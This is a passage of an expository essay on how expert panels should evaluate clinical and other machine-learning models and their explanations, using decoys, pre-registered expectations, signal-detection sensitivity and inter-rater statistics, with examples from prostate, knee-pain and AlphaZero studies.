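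Developers can test a surprising direction of effect by retraining the model with a constraint that forces it to follow the experts' expectation. If accuracy stays the same, the model can fit the data equally well without the surprising direction. If accuracy falls, the pattern is probably in the data, and someone has to find out why. In the pneumonia records, forcing asthma to raise the predicted risk would probably have reduced accuracy slightly, because asthmatics in those records did die less often. The constraint would still have been right for a hospital deciding whom to admit.

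### Which model the clinicians preferred

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognise the model that followed clinical expectations. Six clinicians each judged 36 patients, or 216 in all. For each patient they saw two bar charts of SHAP values, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained one. Each chart showed the five features that mattered most to the prediction, and whether they raised or lowered it. The clinicians chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Nobody told them how the models differed, but they had watched a ten-minute video on reading the charts and taken a short test on it.

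The researchers had made the differences easy to find. They used models trained on only 400 patients, because at that size the constrained and unconstrained models were about equally accurate but behaved differently, and picked nine pairs whose SHAP values were especially far apart. Even so, the clinicians chose the constrained model only 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). Their average confidence was almost the same whether they chose the constrained model (2.62) or the unconstrained one (2.65).

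Vallon and colleagues report these figures in an appendix and instead emphasise that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two sets of SHAP values for a patient were further apart. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of that choice by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). The researchers conclude that clinicians are better at telling the models apart when the models differ more, and that developers might one day use such choices to improve a model.

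That conclusion seems too generous. A rough estimate from the slope and the overall rate, ignoring differences among the nine pairs, is that clinicians chose the constrained model about 62% of the time when the distance was two units above average, but only about 34% when it was two units below. If they had simply been unable to distinguish similar models, the second figure should have been close to 50%. Either they preferred the unconstrained model when the two were similar, for which there is no obvious reason, or some of the slope is due to chance. The regression also adjusted for the pair of models but not for the clinician, although each clinician gave 36 answers.

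The form of the charts may explain why clinicians did not favour the model built on clinical expectations. A bar can show that a PSA level of 8 lowers a patient's predicted survival, but not whether a level of 10 would lower it less, which is the kind of fault the constraints removed. The clinicians would have needed a curve, or the same patient with several PSA levels, to see that. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may not have shown the difference between the models in a way clinicians could interpret. A panel can therefore accept a model that violates its members' stated beliefs if the charts they are given don't show the violation.

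### Whether to build expectations into a model

The prostate model, like Pazzani and colleagues' rules, was constrained to match experts' expectations, so its agreement with experts about the direction of the nine effects is not evidence that it is sound. A panel could still usefully examine the sizes of those effects and how the model uses the other 14 features, because the constraints determined neither. The accuracy comparison is mainly evidence about the clinicians' beliefs. Accuracy held up under their constraints and fell under the reversed ones, so those beliefs seem to fit the data at least as well as the unconstrained curves did.

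Vallon and colleagues still have a good case for constraining the model. Doing so did not reduce accuracy on their data, and it improved accuracy when there were few patients to learn from. If the data don't determine how a model behaves, it makes sense to use reliable knowledge rather than leave the behaviour to chance. They add that more data will not always solve the problem, since complex models can pick up small errors in a large dataset. They also argue that clinicians may refuse to use a model whose curves contradict what they know, as Pazzani and colleagues' experiment suggests.

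The main risk is that the experts are wrong. A strict constraint overrides even strong contrary evidence in the data, and for the prostate model a majority of five clinicians was enough to put a feature forward. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, call it potentially dangerous to treat expert knowledge as the truth, and propose a softer method. They define a credible model as an interpretable one that gives reasons at least partly consistent with established knowledge and predicts at least as well as other models. This is close to what other researchers call justifiability, but it adds a requirement for accuracy.

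Their method is for models that add up weighted features. Experts mark some features as known to matter. Training then minimises the model's errors plus a penalty on its weights:

penalty = U + √(U² + K²)

Here U is the sum of the sizes of the weights on unmarked features, and K is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on marked ones. Suppose that two features carry exactly the same information, that experts have marked only one of them, and that the model needs a total weight of 1 to predict well:

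| Weight on the marked feature | Weight on the unmarked feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + √(0 + 1) = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + √(0.25 + 0.25) = 1.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + √(1 + 0) = 2 |

All three versions make the same predictions, so training selects the one with the smallest penalty, which uses only the feature that experts recognise. But if a feature that experts recognise is unrelated to the outcome, giving it weight adds to the penalty without reducing the errors, and training tends to drop it. Expert knowledge therefore mostly affects the choice between models that fit the data equally well.

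Wang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks of predicting patients' risk. By a standard measure of ranking, its ranking of features matched lists of established risk factors about twice as well as the next most credible method's did on one task, and about ten times as well on the other. Because the penalty is designed to favour known factors, this shows only that the penalty works.

### Unfamiliar ideas in chess

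A developer who removes every result that surprises experts will also remove any they could have learnt from. Researchers need a standard other than the experts' beliefs to find out whether a surprise is worth learning from. Chess has one, because its rules determine who wins.

AlphaZero is a chess program that learnt by playing against itself, without using any human games. Researchers at first looked inside it for concepts that people already had, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many of these could be read from the program's internal activity. But a search that starts from human concepts is unlikely to find any that people lack.

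Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for unfamiliar ones. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines that it had considered. They then searched for a pattern of internal activity that was stronger along the chosen line, and called such a pattern a concept. This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

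- They trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.
- They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from games between people.

In one position that illustrates a concept, most players would capture a pawn beside the enemy king and attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which gives the opponent time to recover. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

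Four grandmasters took part in the study. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, give the scores. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

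| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after. There was no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier, so some of the improvement may have other causes. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. Schut and colleagues suggest that these players fell back on strategies they knew better.

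The grandmasters liked many of the ideas, though one called a pawn advance in front of the player's own king "not natural". Their approval did not affect the scores, because a move counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move. This made the study a demanding form of forward prediction, since the players' own judgement had led them to a different move in three quarters of the first puzzles.

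The study shows that the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves. It shows that they became better at chess only if those moves are good, and the evidence for that comes from outside the study, from a match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), an interview with the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, points out that professional players once had to ask whether a program's advice was right, but that programs' moves are now close to perfect, as far as anyone can tell. It adds that experts in most other fields still have to question a prediction as well as work out how to use it.

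### Knee pain that radiologists' grades did not explain

Medicine has no equivalent of winning a game, but patients can report outcomes, such as pain, that don't depend on expert judgement. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from signs on an X-ray, and these signs had long seemed only weakly related to pain. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* that researchers might have left out the features that best distinguish painful knees.

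In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) asked whether such missing features could help explain why Black patients report more knee pain. Black patients had severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall. The average gap in pain scores between Black and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of this gap, or about one point. Causes outside the knee, such as stress, could explain much of the rest.

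The researchers trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review of the field, reports that the training set had 2,877 people and the validation set another 1,295. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the gap, or about four and a half points. Slides published by the National Academies conclude that if an image of the knee predicts the pain, then the pain is in the knee. The slides also report that the network's predictions explained 2.0 times as much of the gap in pain between income groups as the standard grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups.

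The researchers tested the network against patients' reports of their own pain, using people whose data it had not been trained on, so the result did not depend on anyone finding its reasoning plausible. If they had trained it to reproduce radiologists' grades, as is common in medical imaging, it would have learnt to ignore whatever the grades leave out. A panel of radiologists who compared its heat maps with the signs they normally look for might also have marked it down for finding something new.

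The conclusion in the slides also assumes that the network relied on the condition of the joint. An X-ray can contain traces of the patient's build or of the machine that took it, and either could be related to pain. Accurate predictions for new patients show that the image contains information about pain, but not which part of the image it comes from or what a doctor should treat. The asthma rule would also have predicted well for new patients at the same hospitals. It failed because the hospitals wanted to know what would happen to asthmatics without intensive care, which they could not learn from their records.

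## How to design a panel study whose verdict concerns the model

The researchers who studied knee pain could test their network against patients' own reports, but researchers who have only a panel of experts must rely on its verdict. That verdict is evidence about the model only if a different model or explanation would probably have changed it. If three obstetricians would approve any list of risk factors with glucose at the top, their approval of a particular list shows only what they think of glucose, which they could have said without seeing the list.

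Researchers therefore have to find out what the experts would have said about other results, including some from a model that had learnt nothing. They also have to decide in advance which verdicts would count against the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, a literature review, recommends starting from a falsifiable claim about the explanation and specifying which failures to show before choosing examples.

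### Writing expectations down first

Experts need to record their expectations before they see a result, because they can't report them reliably afterwards. Hindsight bias is well established, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* mentions a count of over 800 articles on it. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight.

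Researchers cannot correct answers to "Would you have predicted this?" by subtracting a standard amount, because the direction of the error can depend on how the question is asked. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as about 7 points closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as about 13 points less foreseeable than they had before it happened.

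Medical experience does not prevent such effects. *Using case vignettes* describes a study in which 191 emergency physicians, general practitioners and other doctors rated the quality of care in four cases. In three of them, the doctors rated the care lower if they had read that the patient did badly. Likewise, a doctor who knows that a woman developed gestational diabetes may rate a model's explanation more highly because its prediction was correct, so researchers should withhold the true outcome until the doctor has finished rating.

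For each case, the expert reads the patient's record, makes her own prediction, names the factors she thinks matter, and states the direction of each effect and her confidence. She sees the model's result only afterwards.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected some of this information in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Three endocrinologists named the three most influential features for each of a model's insulin recommendations. The researchers calculated what share of those features appeared among the top three, five or ten in the algorithm's explanation. The endocrinologists also decided by majority vote whether each item in the explanation had the right feature, the right direction and a suitable size. These separate judgements are more informative than a single plausibility score, since an item can have the right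 feature but the wrong direction.

The endocrinologists compared an early version of the explanations with the final one, without knowing which was which. Before that, doctors and engineers had added medical constraints to the calculation that produced the explanations, and refined them until an expert panel confirmed that the explanations fitted medical common sense. The constraints applied to the explanations, not to the insulin model. Closer agreement with experts shows that the constraints worked, but it could have occurred even if the insulin model used the patient's data quite differently.

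### What random factors would score

A panel's approval rate means little until one knows how often the panel would approve of factors chosen at random. Suppose that each of three reviewers independently calls a random factor plausible 60% of the time, and that a factor passes with two votes out of three:

- all three approve: 0.6³ = 0.216
- exactly two approve: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432
- the factor passes: 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

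So the panel would pass about 65% of random factors. The result depends heavily on how lenient the reviewers are:

| Random factors that each reviewer accepts | Random factors that pass with two votes out of three |
|---|---|
| 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 73% | 82% |
| 80% | 90% |

Lella and colleagues reported 82% agreement for their gestational-diabetes model. If 65% of random factors would pass review, the model could reach 82% with about half of its factors certain to pass and the rest random (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.648 = 0.82). If each reviewer accepted 73% of random factors, a randomly chosen list would score as well as the model. That acceptance rate is quite possible when the variables have been preselected for clinical importance.

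Researchers have to measure this baseline because reviewers do not vote independently. If all three always voted the same way, the panel would pass 60% of random factors instead of 65%. To measure it, researchers can draw factors at random from the variables the model used, arrange them in lists that look like the model's, and mix these lists with the real ones.

Another useful comparison is a list of textbook risk factors, identical for every patient and written by someone who has never seen the model. A model could easily beat random lists just by putting glucose first every time. If the panel likes the textbook list as much as the model's lists, its approval does not show that the model has learnt anything specific about individual patients.

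### Decoys

Lists of random factors are one kind of decoy. Decoys work like placebos in medicine. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) explains that a medical treatment counts as effective only if it does more than a placebo. People respond to placebos in software too. The paper cites a finding that social-media users were more satisfied when they had settings for their news feed, even if the settings did nothing.

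Different decoys test for different things:

| Decoy | How researchers make it | What follows if experts accept it as often as real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised model | They replace the model's weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. | Approval is no evidence that the model has learnt anything. |
| Shuffled diagnoses | They reassign the diagnoses among the patients at random, retrain the model and explain its output. | Approval is no evidence that the model has learnt how the patients' data relate to the disease. |
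| Shuffled descriptions | They give each internal feature a description written for another feature. | Approval is no evidence that a description fits its own feature. |
| Swapped case | They show the explanation for one patient beside another patient's record. | Approval is no evidence that an explanation fits its own patient. |

Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of randomised model to test heat maps, but here experts make the comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that the usual automatic scores were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, so they recommend routine comparisons with randomised models.

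Other measures do distinguish real features from random ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the features of sparse autoencoders with random features, and shuffled the descriptions among features. Real features in a language model's later layers had more explainable effects on its output, whereas nobody could interpret the effects of random features, even in those layers. A panel may therefore learn more from seeing what happens when researchers change a feature's activity than from seeing only the texts on which it is active.

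*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by swapping them between cases. Two language models wrote explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use and also served as the readers. The readers answered 47.9% of questions correctly with the correct explanations and 45.8% with explanations from other cases. Explanations made the readers more confident, but the researchers attribute this to the presence of text rather than its content. Human experts might do better, so the experiment mainly shows how swapped explanations can reveal that an explanation's content isn't helping.

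*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) gave some participants useful explanations while they practised puzzles and gave others explanations that sounded relevant but contained nothing useful. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but those with useful explanations scored higher. A panel study that asked only about satisfaction would have missed the difference.

### Measuring sensitivity

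Suppose a panel accepts 85% of real explanations and 65% of decoys. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish signals from noise, provides a way to express the difference. It assumes that each explanation makes a stronger or weaker impression on an expert, who accepts it if the impression exceeds some threshold. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, one for real explanations and one for decoys, the sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

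sensitivity = z(0.85) − z(0.65) = 1.04 − 0.39 = 0.65

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.85) is the point with 85% of the area under the curve to its left. A sensitivity of zero means the panel cannot tell real explanations from decoys. At a sensitivity of 0.65, an expert shown one of each side by side would pick the real one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

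A stricter panel might accept 55% of real explanations and 30% of decoys. Its sensitivity would also be 0.65, although its approval rate would be 30 points lower. Researchers who compared only the approval rates would conclude that the first panel had seen better explanations, even though it may only have been more lenient.

With the same rates, if half of the explanations are real, one that the first panel accepts is real with probability 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), or 57%. One that it rejects is real with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.35), or 30%. A rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance because it moves the probability further from the initial 50%.

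Sensitivity can also be negative. If a classifier relies on the hospital's stamp and its heat maps accurately show this, radiologists may reject the real maps more often than the decoys. Their verdict would still depend on the model and would reveal a fault in it. A positive value shows only that real explanations contain something convincing that the decoys lack, which may be much less than a full account of the model.

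Statisticians use a similar method to test whether a pattern in a graph is real. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes the lineup protocol, in which an observer tries to pick out the graph of the actual data from others made from data without the pattern. With 20 graphs, a guess is right one time in 20. In an example from *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 observers picked the real graph, compared with an expected 3.6 from guessing. Most observers missed it, but the group's result was some evidence that it looked different. Experts could try to pick out the trained model's heat map from 19 decoys in the same way.

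### What consensus is worth

Studies often report how far the panel's members agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure for several reviewers, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect consensus, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose three reviewers judge 100 factors:

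| Reviewers who call the factor plausible | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 0 | 6 |

If a factor needs two of the three votes to pass, 82 of the 100 factors pass. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of reviewers who gave the same answer. All three pairs agree on each of the 66 unanimous factors, and one pair in three agrees on each of the other 34, which gives (66 + 34/3)/100 = 0.773. The reviewers said "plausible" in 236 of their 300 answers, or 78.7%, so two answers drawn at random would match with probability 0.787² + 0.213² = 0.664. Kappa is (0.773 − 0.664)/(1 − 0.664), or 0.32. A panel can therefore approve 82% of factors with fairly weak consensus.

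Reviewers who had all learnt the same false rule could reach a kappa of 1, so a high kappa would not make the verdict more informative about the model. Colleagues often share such beliefs because they trained in the same hospitals and follow the same guidelines. If a guideline exaggerates the importance of age, they will probably all be too ready to accept lists that rank age first.

The following formula gives the number of independent experts to which n correlated ones are equivalent, if every pair has the same correlation ρ:

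effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five experts whose judgements correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent experts. Ten would be equivalent to 1.6, and no number of them could exceed 1.7. Five experts from different backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.2, would be equivalent to 2.8. Only correlation between the experts' errors weakens the panel, not agreement that arises because they are all right. Kappa cannot be used to distinguish shared knowledge from shared error, but decoys can sometimes reveal shared error, if the experts all accept the same false explanation.

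The size of a panel is therefore an imperfect guide to its reliability. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, partly because other research suggests that about ten experts are needed for a stable measure of consensus. They acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A study using ten colleagues from one department would not automatically be rated high-risk, though those colleagues might have less independent knowledge between them than five specialists from different countries.

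Methods for combining votes can also go wrong when errors are correlated. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked crowd workers whether images showed a given concept, and estimated that the workers were wrong 13% of the time. They combined the answers using Bayes' rule, assuming that each worker errs independently. If a concept appears in 1% of images and three workers all say it is present, this method gives a 75% probability that they are right. But if the three always made the same mistakes, their votes would give no more evidence than one vote, and the probability would be only 6%.

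### Asking separate questions

"Does this make sense?" lets an expert answer whichever question she likes. Researchers can instead ask several questions and check each answer against something other than her opinion:

| Question | What the answer measures | What researchers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Did you expect this? | Agreement with her expectations | The expectations she wrote down |
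| Do you think it is true of patients? | Her belief about medicine | New data on patients |
| Is it clear? | Perceived interpretability | Her own account of what the result shows |
| Would it help you to decide? | Perceived usefulness | Her decisions with and without it |

A panellist cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, so none of these questions covers faithfulness. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) reports that doctors' trust in a model depended on how well its explanations matched their prior knowledge, while computer science students' trust depended on how faithful the explanations were. A trust rating can therefore mean different things depending on who is on the panel.

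Experts may confuse two things even when asked about them separately. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that clinicians rated two kinds of explanation, heat maps and scores for regions of the face, similarly useful and used the two names interchangeably. The researchers concluded that the clinicians had not distinguished between them. A short test beforehand can reveal this problem. The evaluation in *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining weather models, began with structured tasks to confirm that its three experts could read the display.

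The wording of the instructions can also reduce bias. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) cites an experiment in which telling people to look for evidence both for and against a claim reduced the incidence of myside bias, a close relative of confirmation bias, from 50% to 27.5%. A panel study could ask experts to give one reason to accept each explanation and one reason to doubt it before rating it.

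Experts' understanding of the model needs a separate test, such as forward prediction, in which they predict the model's output. The informative cases are those where the expectations experts recorded at the start differ from the model's predictions.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) combined such a test with decoys in experiments with 1,150 crowd workers. Participants saw images with a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for new images. While learning, some saw heat maps, some saw none, and a control group saw decoys that marked whatever stood out in the image. Nobody saw maps during the test.

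One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, so participants who looked only at the animal would often predict the classifier's answer wrongly. In the last of three sessions, those who had learnt without maps were right 62.9% of the time, those with decoys 61.4%, and those with GradCAM maps 84.1%. Since the decoys did not help, the improvement probably came from what the GradCAM maps showed about the classifier. However, when the classifier had misidentified half the photographs, none of the six heat-map methods was more useful overall than having no maps. Here, as with the foolish-rule model that González and colleagues trained, participants could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

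### The 2025 framework as a protocol

*Evaluating Explainability*, the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical AI, already scores consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness separately. Its scorecard also records who will use the explanation, for what task, and when the method is known to fail. Researchers can measure the first three properties on existing data. To measure usefulness, they can compare medical professionals' accuracy or speed on a task with and without the explanation. The framework therefore never requires a doctor to judge fidelity by looking at the explanation. The paper applies the framework to mammograms but does not measure usefulness in that example.

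The framework places the plausibility test before the fidelity test, and both before the study with experts, to save the experts' time. But this order can discard a faithful explanation of a flawed model before any expert sees it. It would be better to test fidelity first and show experts every faithful explanation, however implausible.

Faithfulness scores cannot replace testing with experts. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted whether a heat-map method would help people in practice.

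The framework has no pass marks, so researchers have to justify their own for each application. For the parts that involve people, a minimum standard would be that a real explanation should improve an expert's decisions more than a decoy, an empty explanation, does.

### Practical objections

A panel study needs decoys, even if they take up half of the experts' limited time, because without them researchers cannot interpret the verdicts on the real explanations. With 100 real explanations and 100 decoys, acceptance rates of 85% and 65% differ by 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 32. With only 20 of each, the same rates give an interval from about −6 to 46, so the panel might be unable to tell real explanations from decoys. Both intervals treat the judgements as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. At a minute each, the 200 judgements in the larger study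 take a little over three hours.

Researchers can also choose cases more carefully. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the number of images they needed by a factor of about 30 by selecting those that would reveal most about whether a label fitted a neuron. The most useful cases for a panel study are those where a sound model and a flawed one would produce different explanations. Researchers who can recruit only three experts can still use them to find faults in a tool, as *XALIGN* did in what it calls a formative evaluation. They should be cautious about reporting percentages from so few people.

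A more serious objection is that decoys may mislead the experts. *Evaluating Explainability* cites a study in which readers of medical images performed worse when a computer's marks were deliberately wrong. Kliegr and colleagues warn that repeated statements become more believable, and that even someone who has rejected a rule may later accept a similar one more readily. Researchers should therefore use decoys only with past cases, never in the care of current patients. Afterwards, they should explain to the experts why each decoy is false, since Kliegr and colleagues report that addressing misinformation directly is the best way to correct it.

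Experts can know beforehand that some explanations are decoys, as long as they don't know which ones. The warning will probably make them stricter with all the explanations, but the sensitivity calculation accounts for this.

Several explanations can be valid at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to scoring an explanation against a single reference, because people explain the same decision differently, particularly when the task is ambiguous. One obstetrician may name glucose and another the obesity that contributed to it, without either being wrong. The study should therefore let experts record several acceptable explanations and accept one they had not thought of. For images, *Evaluating Explainability* similarly suggests counting the surrounding anatomy that radiologists look at as well as the lesion.

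Decoys have the same problem. An explanation taken from another patient may also be good for this one if both have high glucose, so an expert who accepts it has not made a mistake. Researchers can reduce the problem by swapping explanations only between patients for whom the experts had written down different factors.
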